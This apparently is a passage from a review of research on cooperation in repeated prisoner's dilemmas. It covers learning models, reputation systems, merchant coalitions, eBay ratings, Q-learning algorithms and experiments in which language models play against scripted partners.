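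The even spread suggested a level-k model, which assumes that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses a good reply to level-0 players, and a level-2 player chooses a good reply to level-1 players. Gill and Rosokha identified 18 per cent of students as level 1 and 26 per cent as level 2, using the allowance for noise that let them classify the most students. The rest fitted both descriptions or neither.

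They present these figures only as a demonstration that the method works, because the shares change with the amount of noise allowed. An even spread of beliefs may also mean that a student had no idea what to expect. A level-1 player would choose a good reply to those beliefs, but none of the 16 students in the largest group did so in the game with the lowest reward. The level-k idea fits the finite game of Aoyagi and colleagues better, where some subjects expected others to defect from round 7 and started defecting one round earlier themselves.

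Beliefs became more accurate by the 25th game at all three reward levels. Students who had met more cooperative opponents became more optimistic, but initial beliefs still predicted later choices. A student who was 10 points more optimistic before the first game was about 3 points more likely to open with cooperation in later games, after allowing for that student's first choice and later experience.

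Gill and Rosokha also measured personality with a questionnaire. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on trust cooperated about 2 points more and were about 2 points more optimistic in the last game. Trust made no detectable difference in the first game. It seems to have affected how students learned, because trusting students responded more to cooperative opponents and distrustful students responded more to uncooperative ones. The effects are small, and trust was the only one of five traits that had a consistent effect, so the result needs replication.

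### A learning rule worked by hand

Researchers can also fit a learning rule to players' moves alone, without asking about their beliefs. In the model that Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted to their 2011 data, each player thinks that everybody uses either Tit-for-Tat or Always Defect. The player estimates how common each strategy is from the opening moves of past partners, works out what each would earn, and usually chooses the one that would earn more.

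Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, replaced beliefs with a simpler mechanism. A player becomes more likely to repeat an opening move that has earned points. The probability of cooperating in round 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βΔ + E))).

Here Δ is the distance of δ above the risk-dominance threshold, δ − (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), and E is the player's experience, which starts at zero. After each game,

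new E = old E + λ × a × V,

where a is 1 if the player opened with cooperation and −1 if with defection, and V is the player's total rescaled payoff from that game. The fitted values are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182.

Players in the model do not learn after round 1. They all follow Breitmoser's Semi-Grim pattern, cooperating 99.5 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 35.5 per cent after one player has defected, and 1.2 per cent after mutual defection.

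In the running example at δ = 0.75, Δ is 0.25, so α + βΔ is 0.055 and Anna cooperates in the first round of her first game 51 per cent of the time. Suppose she does, and both players cooperate for four rounds. In the first round of her second game she cooperates again, but her partner defects, and both then defect for three more rounds.

| Game | V | Change in E | E afterwards | Chance that she opens the next game with cooperation |
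|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.182 × 4 = 0.728 | 0.728 | 69% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.182 × (−0.5) = −0.091 | 0.637 | 67% |

The bad game undoes little of the good game's effect because cooperation earned four points and being exploited lost only half a point. Long games encourage cooperation for the same reason, since each additional round of mutual cooperation adds another point.

The two models make opposite predictions about a player who defects on a cooperator. Suppose Anna defects in the first round of her first game while her partner cooperates, earns 1.5, and both then defect. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, her experience becomes −0.273, and her chance of cooperating next time falls from 51 to 45 per cent. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's model, the same game makes her more likely to cooperate, because she has met someone who seems to play Tit-for-Tat.

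Gill and Rosokha's data give the first model some support. Students who had just used a strategy that opens with defection were slightly more likely to use one again if their opponent's strategy was cooperative. But players who learn by forming beliefs could do the same if they concluded that there were many people to exploit.

### Predicting sessions that the model has not seen

A model with enough parameters can fit almost any set of past choices, so Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder judged each model by how well it predicted new sessions. They used 161 sessions from 17 papers, with 2,612 participants. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the sessions and predicted cooperation in the remaining tenth, using only the payoffs, δ and the number and lengths of the games. They repeated this for each tenth until they had predicted every session.

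They also ran two harder tests. In one, they predicted games whose Δ lay outside the range used for fitting. In the other, they fitted the models to the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others. The table shows their results converted into typical errors (root mean squared errors) in a session's average cooperation rate, in percentage points.

| Method | New sessions | Unfamiliar range of Δ | Second halves |
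|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Straight line in Δ | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best general-purpose machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Learning about round 1 only | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

The small advantage over machine learning could be due to chance for new sessions of a familiar kind, but it is clearer in the harder tests. Dal Bó and Fréchette's model, extended to allow for slips, had an error of 13.8 points on new sessions, about the same as the straight line.

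Letting players also learn about their moves after round 1 added parameters but made the predictions no better. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder suggest that people may not bother to learn about these later moves because they would gain so little. In their calculations, a player among others who follow the fitted rule earns 43.6 per session without learning, 54.3 by learning only about round 1, and 55.4 by learning about every round.

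Chance also has a large effect on cooperation in the model. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 identical learners in the 2011 treatment with a reward of 48 and δ = 0.5. After 10,000 games, cooperation rates in the middle 90 per cent of groups ranged from 0 to 79 per cent. Random opening moves and game lengths pushed some groups towards cooperation and others away from it. An experimenter who runs two or three sessions of such a game could easily mistake this variation for a treatment effect.

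The model predicts that Δ has a weaker effect on cooperation when g is larger relative to ℓ. Too few experiments compared games with the same Δ but a different split of g + ℓ to test this prediction.

### Learning about strategies, and teaching

Both of these models simplify what a player can learn about. A player who learns only how often the partner makes each move, as in fictitious play, never finds a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. At the other extreme, a player could learn about whole strategies. But people see only moves, so a model of strategy learning has to specify which strategies a player infers from a sequence of moves.

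Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *A Generalized Approach to Belief Learning in Repeated Games*, proposed a method for this, with strategies written as finite automata. They tested it on the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and two games in which players mainly need to coordinate. The models matched subjects' behaviour substantially better with strategies than with single moves. This is consistent with the success of the model in which players learn only about round 1, because those players also respond to the partner's last move, although they don't learn how to respond.

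The learners described so far ignore the fact that other people are learning too. In *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000) mixed such learners with more sophisticated players who forecast what the learners will do. The learners follow a rule called experience-weighted attraction (EWA), which scores each option by what it earned when chosen and, with less weight, what it would have earned when not chosen. A farsighted sophisticated player may accept a loss now to change what the learners do later, which Camerer and colleagues call strategic teaching.

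Suppose, for example, that the firm's customers judge it by counting its past efforts, and begin as if they had seen high effort once and low effort three times. They buy the customised product if high effort is at least as common as low. A short-sighted firm makes low effort and earns 1 in every round. A teaching firm makes high effort from the start. It earns 0 for two rounds, until the counts reach three each, and then earns 2 per round for as long as it keeps up the effort. Teaching is at least as profitable if 2δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.71.

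Here the firm acquires a reputation even though no customer suspects that it is committed to high effort, a suspicion the standard models of reputation require. Camerer and colleagues found that their model predicted behaviour better than a version of the standard equilibrium approach in which players make mistakes but choose better options more often. Chong, Camerer and Ho later combined the two ideas in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*. In their model, a long-run player of unknown type meets a series of short-run players, some of whom learn by a rule with a single parameter. The model includes the equilibrium with mistakes as a special case, so researchers can use the data to test whether learners and teachers add anything to it.

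### Stated beliefs and fitted rules compared

Stated beliefs explain particular choices better than the fitted learning model does. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model predicts that after seven rounds of mutual cooperation, players will cooperate 99.5 per cent of the time whether or not the game is about to end, because the model covers only open-ended games. The beliefs that Aoyagi and colleagues measured differ sharply between the two cases, and so do cooperation rates. But experimenters can measure beliefs only once people are playing, whereas the fitted model can forecast behaviour before the experiment starts.

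The two approaches also differ in how they explain variation between people. In the fitted model, everyone follows the same rule, and some players become persistent defectors in a favourable game because of the partners they happened to meet. But many subjects' stated beliefs were far from anything they had experienced, so people must also start with different expectations. Even so, adding a second type of learner to the model barely improved its forecasts, probably because individual differences largely average out over a session.

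Such differences may matter more in large populations, as differences in learning speed did in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations. Laboratory sessions usually have around 15 people, so they are poorly suited to detecting this effect.

The experiment that Andres and colleagues registered in June 2026 could test the fitted rule. The rule uses only rescaled payoffs, so it predicts the same cooperation whenever g, ℓ and δ are the same, however much money a wrong choice costs. If subjects learn faster when mistakes cost more, λ cannot be the same in every experiment.

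## Changing partners: records, markets and trading communities

A player who cheats a fixed partner has to face that partner again, but a trader in a large market may never again meet the person he cheated, so other people must do some of the punishing. To do so, they have to find out what happened and have a reason to act on it.

Personal revenge quickly becomes a weaker deterrent as a community grows. Suppose villagers pair off at random in every round of the running example, and each plays Grim separately with every neighbour. If Anna defects on Ben, she gains 1 point now and loses 2 points at every later meeting with him. In a village of 20 they meet once in 19 rounds on average, so cooperating is better for her only if δ is at least 0.905. In a town of 1,000, δ must be at least 0.998. If the two always played each other, 1/3 would be enough.

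### Contagion

Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that strangers can cooperate even if they know nothing about each other's past. Each player cooperates until someone defects on them, then defects on everyone. One defection therefore spreads through the community until others defect on the player who started it.

With four people and δ = 0.75, Anna earns 4 if she defects on Ben in round 1, and both of them are defectors in round 2. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, and the defection doesn't spread that round. Otherwise they defect on the other two, and after that nobody cooperates. Anna's expected total is 9 points, compared with 12 for cooperating throughout and 7 for defecting on a fixed Grim partner. Ben expects 6.7 points if he starts defecting at once and 6.2 if he cooperates for one more round, so the threat is credible. Cooperation needs a δ of at least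 about 0.54 here.

The number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to spread through a town of 1,000 and at least 20 through a city of a million. The patience required to sustain cooperation therefore grows slowly with the population.

In the simplest version, however, a single mistake eventually destroys all cooperation. Very patient victims may also prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the collapse. Ellison dealt with both problems by making the punishment milder, for example by having everyone start afresh at occasional random times set by a public signal. Occasional slips then do little harm if the players are patient enough. But Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that this holds for a community of fixed size. If the population grows while the error rate stays the same, somebody slips in almost every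 round.

A few people who always defect do even more damage. Suppose each person in a town of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of always defecting. The town will have about ten such people, but eleven is nearly as likely as ten. If Anna starts defecting too, the town looks much as it would with one more person who always defects, so the others hardly change their behaviour. She therefore loses almost nothing by defecting, and neither does anybody else. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that in a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs then fall nearly to those of mutual defection in every Nash equilibrium, however patient the players are.

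Recognising other players does not help much if each pair seldom meets, because a player sees only one person's move per round and needs about as many rounds as there are people to check on everyone. Gossip helps because partners who share their opinions of everyone else before they play exchange more information as the population grows. Cooperation then becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions.

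### Leaving and starting again

Many relationships fall between a fixed partnership and a series of strangers, because people can stay with a good partner and leave a bad one, but a cheat can leave too. If every new pair cooperated from the start and nobody could look up a newcomer's past, someone who cheated and moved on after every round would earn 4 per round instead of 3.

New partners can prevent this by delaying cooperation. Suppose each new pair defects for one round and then cooperates until one partner cheats. At δ = 0.75, staying in an established partnership yields an expected 12 points. Cheating and starting again yields 4 points, then 1 with a new partner, then the payoffs from cooperation, for an expected total of 11.5. A costly gift at the start of a relationship serves the same purpose, and Wolitzky mentions wedding rings as an example.

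Online traders can escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this in 2001 and found that newcomers have to accept worse terms than established traders, because otherwise everybody would cheat and come back under another name.

### Image scores and standing

When people can look up a partner's past, they can punish a cheat they have never met. The best-known model of this is in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). Players meet in random pairs, and one of the two can give up some payoff to help the other. Helping raises the helper's public score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player has a threshold and helps anyone whose score is at least that high.

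In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 such meetings each per generation, and more successful strategies left more offspring. After 166 generations everybody used the same strategy, which was to help anyone with a score of zero or better. Nowak and Sigmund also found that cooperation requires the probability of knowing the other player's score to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, which is one-third in the running example.

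Cooperation did not last once mutations were added. As in Tit-for-Tat populations, unconditional helpers multiplied by chance, which allowed defectors to spread until discriminating players drove the defectors out again.

Image scoring also gives people no reason to discriminate between partners who help and partners who don't. Suppose Anna meets Dan, who is known for refusing to help. If she refuses him, her score falls just as it would if she refused someone who always helps. Her later earnings depend on her own score and not on his, so if helping is worthwhile with one person, it is worthwhile with everyone. She will treat the two differently only if she is exactly indifferent between helping and refusing.

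The economist Robert Sugden had earlier proposed a rule based on standing that removes this difficulty. Everybody begins in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone else in good standing, but refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't affect one's own. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists showed that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable when people sometimes fail to help by mistake. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched systematically for norms that can, and found eight such norms.

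Standing requires far more information than image scoring, though. If Ben refused Dan last week, Anna must know whether Dan was in good standing to judge him. That may depend on whether Dan's own last refusal was justified, which may depend on still earlier refusals. With image scoring, a few missing facts hardly change the total.

People seem to prefer image scoring to the more complex standing rule. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes an experiment with 23 groups of seven people, each including one player secretly instructed never to help anybody. Under standing, refusing to help this player should not harm anyone's reputation. But players who refused were refused help almost as often as image scoring predicts. They also compensated by helping others more, which would be pointless if they expected the group to excuse the refusal.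 Milinski suggests that people use scoring because it still works when they have missed some of what happened.

A reputation can also summarise several actions without requiring a long chain of judgements. Penn Today reports that theorists at Pennsylvania and Princeton treat reputations this way. Sebastián Michel-Mata, who suggested the approach, objected that the existing theory worked only for societies with complex norms and public institutions to enforce agreement.

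### Counting defections

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, studied what people can achieve when a record contains only a person's own past moves. In their model, the record is the number of times that person has defected, and errors occasionally add one to it. A record is good if this number is below a fixed limit. People cooperate when both have good records and defect otherwise. Punishing someone therefore adds a defection to the punisher's own record and brings them closer to the limit.

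This can work only if the allowance is valuable enough to deter cheating but not so valuable that people refuse to spend it on punishment. Let μ be the share of people with good records, and suppose that lives are long and errors rare.

Suppose a player is allowed no more defections. Each meeting with a good partner gives a rescaled payoff of 1, and the first meeting with a bad partner ends the run. The player has μ/(1 − μ) good meetings on average before that, so the last defection in the allowance is worth μ/(1 − μ). Cooperating with a bad partner would save that defection but lose ℓ. The player is therefore willing to punish only if μ/(1 − μ) ≤ ℓ, or equivalently μ ≤ ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

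A newcomer who cheats uses up one defection too, but will miss it only after living long enough to run out of them. The people who have lived that long are the ones with bad records, a share of 1 − μ. The defection is therefore worth only μ to the newcomer, and this has to exceed g, the gain from cheating a good partner. Both requirements can hold together only if

g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 2.5, for example, the share of cooperators can range from just over 50 per cent to 71 per cent. Cooperation is most robust when a player gains little by cheating a cooperator and loses a lot by cooperating with a cheat.

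The running example fails this test, since g is 0.5 and ℓ/(1 + ℓ) is 1/3. No other record of a person's own moves would do better in this example, because defecting gains Anna 1 point whatever her partner does. The future reward for cooperating must be worth at least 1 point for her to cooperate with a cooperator, and at most 1 point for her to punish a defector. She would have to be exactly indifferent, as with image scoring, and the slightest disturbance would break the arrangement.

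One solution is to record the partner's moves as well. Suppose a record stays good as long as both players made the same move in every past meeting, and people with good records cooperate only with each other. Someone who punishes a cheat by defecting then keeps a good record, because both players defected. In the running example this needs a δ of only 1/3, the same as for two fixed partners. The other solution is to let people refuse to deal. Nobody gains by refusing to deal with an honest partner, so refusing to deal with a cheat doesn't look like cheating, and a record of a person's own moves is enough.

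More detailed records can make lending harder to sustain. Wolitzky describes a model by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas in which lenders see a borrower's last few loans. A default about to drop off the record no longer matters to the next lender, who therefore lends again. This makes the effective record one loan shorter, and the same argument repeats until defaults go unpunished. Lending can survive if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted on any of the last few loans.

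### Strangers in the laboratory

*Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs 2008) tested whether contagion works with people. In the experiment, 344 students played a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, for which contagion is an equilibrium in groups of up to 30. Some kept the same partner throughout a repeated game, while others met a random member of their group in every round. The table gives cooperation rates in groups of 14.

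| Matching and information | Very first round | First half of session | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 48% | 46% | 63% |
| Random partners, no information | 43% | 11% | 5% |
| Random partners, shown the average payoff in the partner's last meeting | 52% | 19% | 17% |
| Random partners, shown the partner's last move | 43% | 20% | 14% |

In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, players with fixed partners and players with random partners began in much the same way, but those with random partners soon stopped cooperating. Groups of six did not cooperate significantly more than groups of 14, although the effects of a defection would have reached the defector much sooner in the smaller groups. When a group switched from fixed to random partners, cooperation collapsed immediately, and the opposite switch restored it just as quickly. The chance of meeting the same person again mattered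 more than the group's habits.

In three other sessions, Duffy and Ochs first asked each student how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before he or she would too. Two-thirds said they would cooperate if enough others did, and on average they required eight. In the repeated games that followed, these students cooperated only about 6 per cent of the time.

Contagion is an equilibrium here, but it relies on each player trusting the whole group. If each person is 90 per cent likely to play along, the chance that all 13 strangers do so is only about 25 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single fixed partner. Information about one past move did little to solve this. That fits the theory of records, in which people have no firm reason to act on such information when g = ℓ, although the theory is about much larger populations.

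Strangers cooperated more in smaller groups with longer games. *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) used groups of four and δ = 0.95, and found that cooperation could last even when nobody knew whom they were facing. Some ways of monitoring and punishing others raised cooperation significantly. Subjects mostly tried to punish selectively, whereas contagion punishes everyone. A later experiment, *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2012), found that Grim described individuals' play badly and that experience did not make groups better at coordinating on cooperation.

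### Merchants

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants in the Muslim Mediterranean whose letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. They sent goods overseas to agents, who could lie about the sale price and keep the difference. Avner Greif argued in articles published in 1989 and 1993 that the merchants formed a coalition whose members shared news by letter and refused to employ any agent who had cheated one of them.

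Greif also explained why a merchant would join a boycott of an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little to lose by cheating again, so he would need higher pay to stay honest than an agent with a good reputation. Joining the boycott is therefore in each merchant's own interest. Refusing to hire someone also works as a punishment when records are simple.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account in 2012, arguing that the letters give little evidence of collective boycotts and that the merchants also relied on courts and ordinary business ties. Greif replied in the same year that many of the legal cases they cited had nothing to do with agents in long-distance trade, and that courts had only a marginal role in that trade.

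Counting cases is unlikely to settle the dispute. A threat that works is seldom carried out, so one would expect few recorded boycotts whether the coalition was very effective or did not exist. Duffy and Ochs's results support Greif in one respect, since they suggest that anonymous strangers could not have kept up such trade without some way of making reputations public. This supports the need for some kind of institution, but that institution could be a court.

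### Buyers and sellers

Online markets keep records that historians lack, and researchers can run experiments in them. In 2006 Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser, John Swanson and Kate Lockwood published an experiment with an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards, who sold matched lots under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more for lots sold under the established name. Because the goods were matched and the seller was the same, the difference must come from the name and its record. The lower prices under the new names also resemble the dues that newcomers pay in theoretical models.

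In a second experiment, they gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings, which had no effect on what buyers would pay. This is surprising, because a negative rating should matter most when there are few others.

The ratings are less informative than they look. When eBay's buyers and sellers could both rate each other, a cheated buyer who gave a bad rating risked getting one back. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay in 2006 and 2007 by Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels, who found that sellers often rated a buyer shortly after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. From 2008 eBay let only buyers give bad ratings, but ratings remained inflated. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported that the median eBay seller had 100 per cent positive feedback. Dissatisfied buyers often left the site without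 giving feedback.

A good record can also bring help where no money changes hands. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, created new profiles on a website where members provide services to each other for free. The profiles differed only in whether they had a history of serving others, and members were more likely to grant requests from those that did.

### Soldiers

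In his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod applied Tit-for-Tat to the trenches of the First World War, using the sociologist Tony Ashworth's research. Small units faced each other for weeks, and in quiet sectors they avoided doing serious harm as long as the other side did the same, and retaliated when it did not. Units that rotated out told their replacements about the arrangement, so it could survive a change of partners. Commanders eventually ended these arrangements by ordering raids, which soldiers could not easily fake.

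The statistician Andrew Gelman objected that this was not a prisoner's dilemma, because a soldier who shoots exposes himself to danger and gains almost nothing at that moment. In the running example, this would be like cutting the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 2. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of a single round, so reciprocity isn't needed to explain it. We would instead need to explain why soldiers shot at all, and their officers' orders are an obvious answer. Axelrod held that weakening the enemy had some value because a major battle might come. Nobody measured how much the soldiers valued this, so we can't tell from the records of the fighting which reading is right.

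### Why field cases seldom reveal how people reason

Most field evidence has the same gap. To compare behaviour with the fully rational benchmark, a researcher has to know the payoffs, the chance of meeting again, and what people believed about each other. In the laboratory, an experimenter sets the payoffs and the chance of meeting again, and can ask participants about their beliefs. In the case of the trenches, researchers dispute even what type of game the soldiers were playing.

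Limited and unlimited reasoners may also behave alike. A merchant who simply avoids cheats will refuse to hire a known one, just like a merchant who has worked through Greif's argument. Institutions also often reduce the reasoning required. A buyer who looks only at the percentage of positive ratings may act much like one who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, because the website has already collected and summarised the evidence.

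The two kinds of player differ most clearly in unusual situations, such as when an honest person has refused to help a shirker. Milinski's colleagues could create that situation by planting someone who never helped. In a market, an outsider can seldom tell why one person refused to deal with another.

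## Learning algorithms and language models as players

When a program plays the game instead of a person, researchers can often find out why it did not cooperate. They know its learning rule or instructions, can change one part while keeping the rest fixed, and can restart it from scratch many times. Recent studies use two kinds of program. Q-learners start with no knowledge of the game and learn only from their payoffs. Language models have already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, some of it about the prisoner's dilemma.

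### How a Q-learner plays

A Q-learner that remembers one round distinguishes four situations, one for each outcome of the previous round. For each situation s it stores two numbers, Q(s, C) and Q(s, D), which estimate the total discounted payoff from cooperating or defecting now and making the best moves afterwards. It usually makes the move with the higher number, but sometimes it moves at random. After each round it updates only the number for the situation and move it has just used:

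new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × the higher of the two numbers for the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one round can shift an estimate.

Suppose two such programs play the running example with δ = 0.75 and α = 0.5. All their numbers start at 8, and the last round was mutual defection. Both happen to defect and earn 1, so the number for defecting after mutual defection falls to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.75 × 8) = 7.5. Cooperating now has the higher number, so both cooperate in the next round. Each earns 3, and the number for cooperating after mutual defection rises to 8.5. If they keep cooperating, the number for cooperating after mutual cooperation climbs towards 12, the value of earning 3 in every round.

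If the programs start with slightly different numbers, only one of them may switch to cooperating. That program earns 0, its number for cooperating falls to 7, and it goes back to defecting. If the two never try cooperating at the same time, their numbers can settle at 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and both then defect permanently.

Mutual cooperation lasts only if the programs also learn to punish. Suppose one program defects at random. If both then go straight back to cooperating, the defection is worth 4 + 0.75 × 12 = 13, more than the 12 from cooperating, so the program learns to defect. If both instead defect for one round and then cooperate again, as two win-stay, lose-shift players do, the defection is worth only 11.5. The table shows the numbers at which each pattern settles.

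| Last round (own move first) | Both always defect: cooperate | Both always defect: defect | Both win-stay, lose-shift: cooperate | Both win-stay, lose-shift: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 4 | 12 | 11.5 |
| C, D | 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 10 |
| D, C | 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 10 |
| D, D | 3 | 4 | 12 | 11.5 |

In both patterns, the program already makes the move with the higher number in each row, so it has no reason to change. A program defects after unequal moves because its partner is about to defect too, so nobody had to program this punishment.

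### Q-learners and people in the same games

Economists became interested in such programs because of pricing. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors reported that Q-learners in a simulated market often learned to keep prices high and punish price cuts. Strategies are hard to describe when there are many possible prices, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma who remembers only one round has just 16 possible rules for replying to it.

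Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the game, which combined the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment with four values of δ. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners on each version, making random moves rarer over time. Training ended when neither Q-learner had changed its preferred moves for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The researchers then recorded 1,000 rounds of play. They took most of the human data from earlier experiments and recruited 240 people for the four versions with a reward of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9.

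The table gives cooperation rates over all rounds. For the last column, training included about 1,000 random trials for each number in a program's memory, instead of about 20.

| δ | Reward for mutual cooperation | p* | People | Q-learners | Q-learners, more random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | Grim never pays | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
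| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. With more random moves, the programs cooperated slightly but significantly more than people in two of the most favourable versions. In most of the others, the programs cooperated less than they had with the standard settings.

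The conditions that predict human cooperation also predict cooperation by Q-learners. Q-learners never cooperated where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and hardly cooperated in several versions where it could. Their cooperation rises as p* falls, but they need a much lower p* than people do. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that across the laboratory games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, people's cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with those of simulated Q-learners under similar conditions.

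A Q-learner has no beliefs about its partner, so p* can't matter to it as a measure of trust, as it does for people. p* probably matters to Q-learners because a program that tries cooperation alone takes a loss, which lowers the value it assigns to cooperating, while two programs that try it together gain more the longer the game is likely to last. p* depends on the size of that loss relative to that gain. It may therefore describe how hard cooperation is to reach for any player who has to find it by trial, whether or not that player thinks about risk.

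### Which strategies the programs learned

In the four most favourable versions of the game, Tit-for-Tat, Grim and their close variants accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of people's estimated strategies. Q-learners that stayed with the same partner hardly ever learned Grim. Some learned Tit-for-Tat, but many learned win-stay, lose-shift, which people hardly use. A program that remembers only one round can learn win-stay, lose-shift, so a lack of memory can't be what keeps people from using it.

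The most common strategy in some favourable versions was one that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which would give each an average of 2 in the running example. Either could do better by always defecting, with payoffs alternating between 4 and 1.

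The programs miss this because they update only one number per round. Their estimate of that defection's value depends on the number for the situation that follows, which they seldom reach. That number may still reflect an early period when both programs always defected, and nothing corrects it once random moves stop. At δ = 0.95 with a reward of 48, 64 per cent of the programs ended up with this strategy, which explains why they cooperated less there than at δ = 0.9. Keeping at least 5 per cent of moves random made the strategy less common but did not eliminate it.

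Training the same two programs together for millions of rounds also differs from laboratory experiments, in which subjects change partners after every game. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated partners within groups of ten programs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in all but two versions. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the programs that still cooperated used Grim. The algorithm still cooperated less than people, but the strategies it learned depended on how it trained.

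### Language models and a partner's reputation

A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can adapt only to what the prompt contains, including the record of earlier rounds. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against a scripted partner. Each player got 5 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, and when only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other 2. With these payoffs p* is about 3 per cent, so cooperation is worth trying with almost any partner.

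Before the first round, the prompt described the partner as cooperative or competitive, or gave no information. The partner then played either a generous or an extortionate strategy. A generous partner always cooperated after the model cooperated, and often did so even after it defected. An extortionate partner cooperated just often enough that the model earned more by cooperating, while ensuring that it earned at least as much as the model. After each round, the model also saw a picture of the partner's facial expression.

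Three models that reason at length before answering (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionists. The partner's stated reputation mattered less, as the models cooperated 62 per cent of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42 per cent with those described as competitive. Facial expressions had no significant overall effect on the models' moves.

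The models differed most in the last round. The table shows how often they cooperated with generous partners in that round. It includes an older model, GPT-4o, and people from an earlier study with the same design.

| Player | Partner described as cooperative | No description | Partner described as competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
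| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 67% | 30% |

With partners described as cooperative and showing friendly expressions, GPT-5.2 put the chance of cooperation in the last round at 88 per cent on average, then defected in all ten games. Pessimism therefore does not explain its defections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar expectations but always cooperated. The GPT-4o row shows that a bad reputation can outlast 19 rounds of generous behaviour. A model that defects because of a partner's reputation will also see less cooperation in return, since even a lenient partner punishes some defections. This partly confirms the model's low opinion of the partner.

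de Melo and colleagues also fitted a simple automaton to each model's play, following Ioannou and Romero. They call this a belief-learning analysis, but it identifies the strategy that best matches the moves and does not estimate how beliefs change. When the partner had a good reputation or none, the three newer models looked like Tit-for-Tat players against extortionists. Against generous partners they almost always looked like unconditional cooperators. This label is weak evidence, because a generous partner never defects on someone who always cooperates, so the models had nothing to punish.

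These results do not extend to all language models. In a smaller test of openly available models, Gemma 4 seldom cooperated with partners described as competitive, even when those partners were generous, and Llama 4 barely distinguished generous partners from extortionists.

### Supplying the beliefs

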